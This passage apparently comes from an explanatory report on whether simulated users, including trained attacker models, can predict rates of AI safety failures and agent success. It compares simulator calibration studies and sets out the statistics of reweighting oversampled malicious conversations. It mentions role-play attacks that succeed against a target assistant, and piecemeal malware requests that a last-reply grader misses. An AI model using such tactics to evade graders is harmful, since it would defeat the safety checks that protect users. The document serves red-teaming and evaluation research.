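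For ordinary users, this seems to have a limited effect. Williams and colleagues also replayed people's conversations with GPT-5.4 itself, which include the users' reactions to its earlier replies. Using these instead of conversations with GPT-5.2 changed no prediction by more than a factor of about 2.5. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar models, and most of the users had no reason to change their approach, unlike a person whose trick has stopped working. The grader also checks only the last reply, so it can miss harm that builds up over a conversation, such as when a malware developer asks for one innocent-looking piece of code after another.

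A simulator could fill this gap by writing the user's next message after the new model's reply. Suh and colleagues suggest a similar method for training assistants, in which short simulated conversations branch off from real ones. In a safety test, this would keep the real mix of opening requests and limit how far the simulator could drift. But it would also bring back the simulator's errors, such as leaving out details a person would mention, so researchers would need to show that the extra messages make predictions more accurate.

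### What practice with a simulator predicts

Suh and colleagues tested simulated users by their effect on the assistants that practised with them. Copies of a small assistant practised with different simulators, including a role-player (a model told to play a human) and a trained simulator (the same model after fine-tuning on WildChat). Two language models scored each practice conversation, and their scores were the reward.

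The 283 participants then each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with help from two of the assistants. They saw both replies side by side, chose the better one and continued from there for at least five turns. The table shows their choices beside each assistant's scores, out of 100, from earlier tests with simulated users.

| Assistant | Score with the role-player | Score with the trained simulator | How often people preferred it to the original |
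|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| After practice with the role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| After practice with the trained simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Practice with the role-player gave no detectable gain. The 95% confidence interval for the 50.6% figure is 46.5% to 54.9%, which includes 50%. For the assistant that practised with the trained simulator, the interval is 54.3% to 61.8%. People also preferred this assistant 57.3% of the time over the one that practised with the role-player.

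The role-player predicted people's preferences poorly. In tests with it, the assistant trained with the role-player gained 20 points, an improvement that people could not detect, and the two trained assistants scored the same. Tests with the trained simulator put all three assistants in a plausible order, but they also showed a 12-point gain for the assistant trained with the role-player, so the simulated users can't be the only source of error. The models that scored these tests had also provided the training reward, and both assistants had probably learned to write responses that those models score highly.

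Using a stronger model as the role-player didn't produce a significantly better assistant, but using a larger trained simulator did. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from WildChat users, language models rated the resulting assistant above the original 75.0% of the time when the simulator had 32 billion parameters and 68.4% when it had 14 billion.

All of this evidence is about helpfulness, because the participants had harmless tasks and chose the reply they liked better. A fraudster would choose the assistant that helped him with the fraud, so in a safety test, a stronger preference for an assistant could mean that it fails more often. No one compared how often a particular failure occurred with simulated users and with real ones.

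### Simulated customers and real ones

Direct comparisons of that kind exist for AI customer-service agents. They use τ-bench, a set of tasks in which a user wants to return a purchase or change a flight and the agent must make the right changes to a database.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks. GPT-4o was the agent throughout and also played the simulated user. The researchers chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, ranging from the agent failing all five simulated attempts to succeeding in all five, so the average success rate with simulated users was 50% by design. With American participants it was 45.2%.

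Those averages look close only because large errors cancelled out. To prevent this, the researchers calculated

Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with human and simulated users at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. The result, called the calibration error, was 15.1 percentage points. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it managed only 39.0% with people.

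Part of the error on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers picked them. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will still fail five times in a row in about a third of cases, so some of the tasks labelled 0% were probably easier than that, and some at the top of the scale were probably harder than their labels suggest. More simulated attempts would have reduced this error.

The simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English (a calibration error of 20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points). The agent succeeded less often with the first group too (39.4%, against 50.6%). Nothing comparable is known about malicious users, but those described in developers' reports include Russian and Korean speakers, whose messages may also differ from the average user's. A simulator that fits the average user could be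 particularly inaccurate for them.

Conversations with people and with simulated users also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. The agent alone was to blame in 48.9% of those with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people. People more often misunderstood something or left part of the task undone. A developer who relied on the simulation would have worked on the wrong problems, even where the success rates matched.

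Zhou and colleagues' larger study found that most prompted customers were easier for the agent than people were, while UserLM-8b and three other specialised simulators were harder. They also calculated calibration errors, which didn't track realism well. Of the 16 simulators with the most detailed results, GPT-4o had the lowest error, at 9.6 points, compared with 8.1 between separate groups of people. Yet GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for resembling people in its style of communication, well below most of the others. UserLM-8b's calibration error was 14.0 points.

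Zhou and colleagues then told GPT-5-mini how people had differed from simulators, and asked it to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, some of its habits became more human, but its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues had more success when they told the simulated user to be less polite, which reduced the error for some of the groups that the simulation had fitted worst. These results suggest that making a simulated user more lifelike in one respect can make its predictions either more or less accurate.

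An error of 10 or 15 percentage points is tolerable when an agent succeeds about half the time. But that level of accuracy is little evidence that a simulator can predict safety failures, which in ChatGPT occurred at rates like 12 in 100,000. To predict rates that low, a simulator would have to be accurate to within a small factor. No study has yet compared failure rates from simulated malicious users with those from real ones.

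### When the attackers are rare

Suppose a tester had a perfect simulator and ran 3,000 representative conversations without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^3000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.1%. There could still be up to about 10,000 failures in ten million conversations.

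If n conversations contain no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Sheahan and Carroll use the same arithmetic to note that a failure with a rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations. Lowering the limit to one in ten million would take 30 million conversations without a failure. OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and it recommends using them alongside red teaming rather than in its place.

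Greater realism cannot help here, because the more closely a simulator matches the real population, the more of its conversations are about harmless topics such as dinner recipes. The solution is to simulate malicious users far more often than they occur in reality and correct for the difference afterwards, as Williams and colleagues propose for future versions of their method.

Imagine that one conversation in 1,000 is malicious and that the target fails in 5% of those and in no others. In 3,000 representative conversations there would be about three malicious ones, and the tester would see no failures 86% of the time. If half the 3,000 are malicious instead, the tester should see about 75 failures. The raw rate of 2.5% is 500 times too high, so each group has to count according to its real share:

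0.001 × 5% + 0.999 × 0% = 0.005%,

or 500 failures in ten million conversations.

A weakness of the correction is that the tester has seen only 1,500 ordinary conversations. Even if none of them contained a failure, the failure rate could be as high as 0.2%. Ordinary users could therefore still cause nearly 20,000 failures in ten million conversations, far more than malicious users cause. Replay is a good way to deal with this. If a developer replayed 700,000 ordinary conversations and found no such failure, the upper limit would fall to about 43 failures in ten million conversations. The developer would then need the simulator only for malicious users, because there are too few of them to test by replay.

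The estimate also depends on how common malicious users are. If they account for one conversation in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the estimate rises from 500 failures to 5,000. Developers can count only the malicious users they catch, so they have to guess how many they miss.

The same correction applies to the mix of approaches among malicious users, so attackers trained for success can also help estimate risk. In the earlier example, training reduced blunt requests for a permit from 70% to 7% of the attacks and increased elaborate role-play from 5% to 74%. The trained attacker's success rate was 51%. Weighting each blunt request by 10 and each role-play by about 1/15 brings the estimate back to the original 17.5%. The tester therefore gets many examples of successful role-play as well as a realistic success rate.

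This correction works only if the attacker still uses every style often enough to measure. If blunt requests had shrunk to one attack in 10,000, each would have to count 7,000 times, and one lucky success could dominate the estimate. The starting model must also have a realistic mix of styles. If the attacker began as an assistant told to play a villain, the correction would only restore the mix of styles the assistant used in that role.
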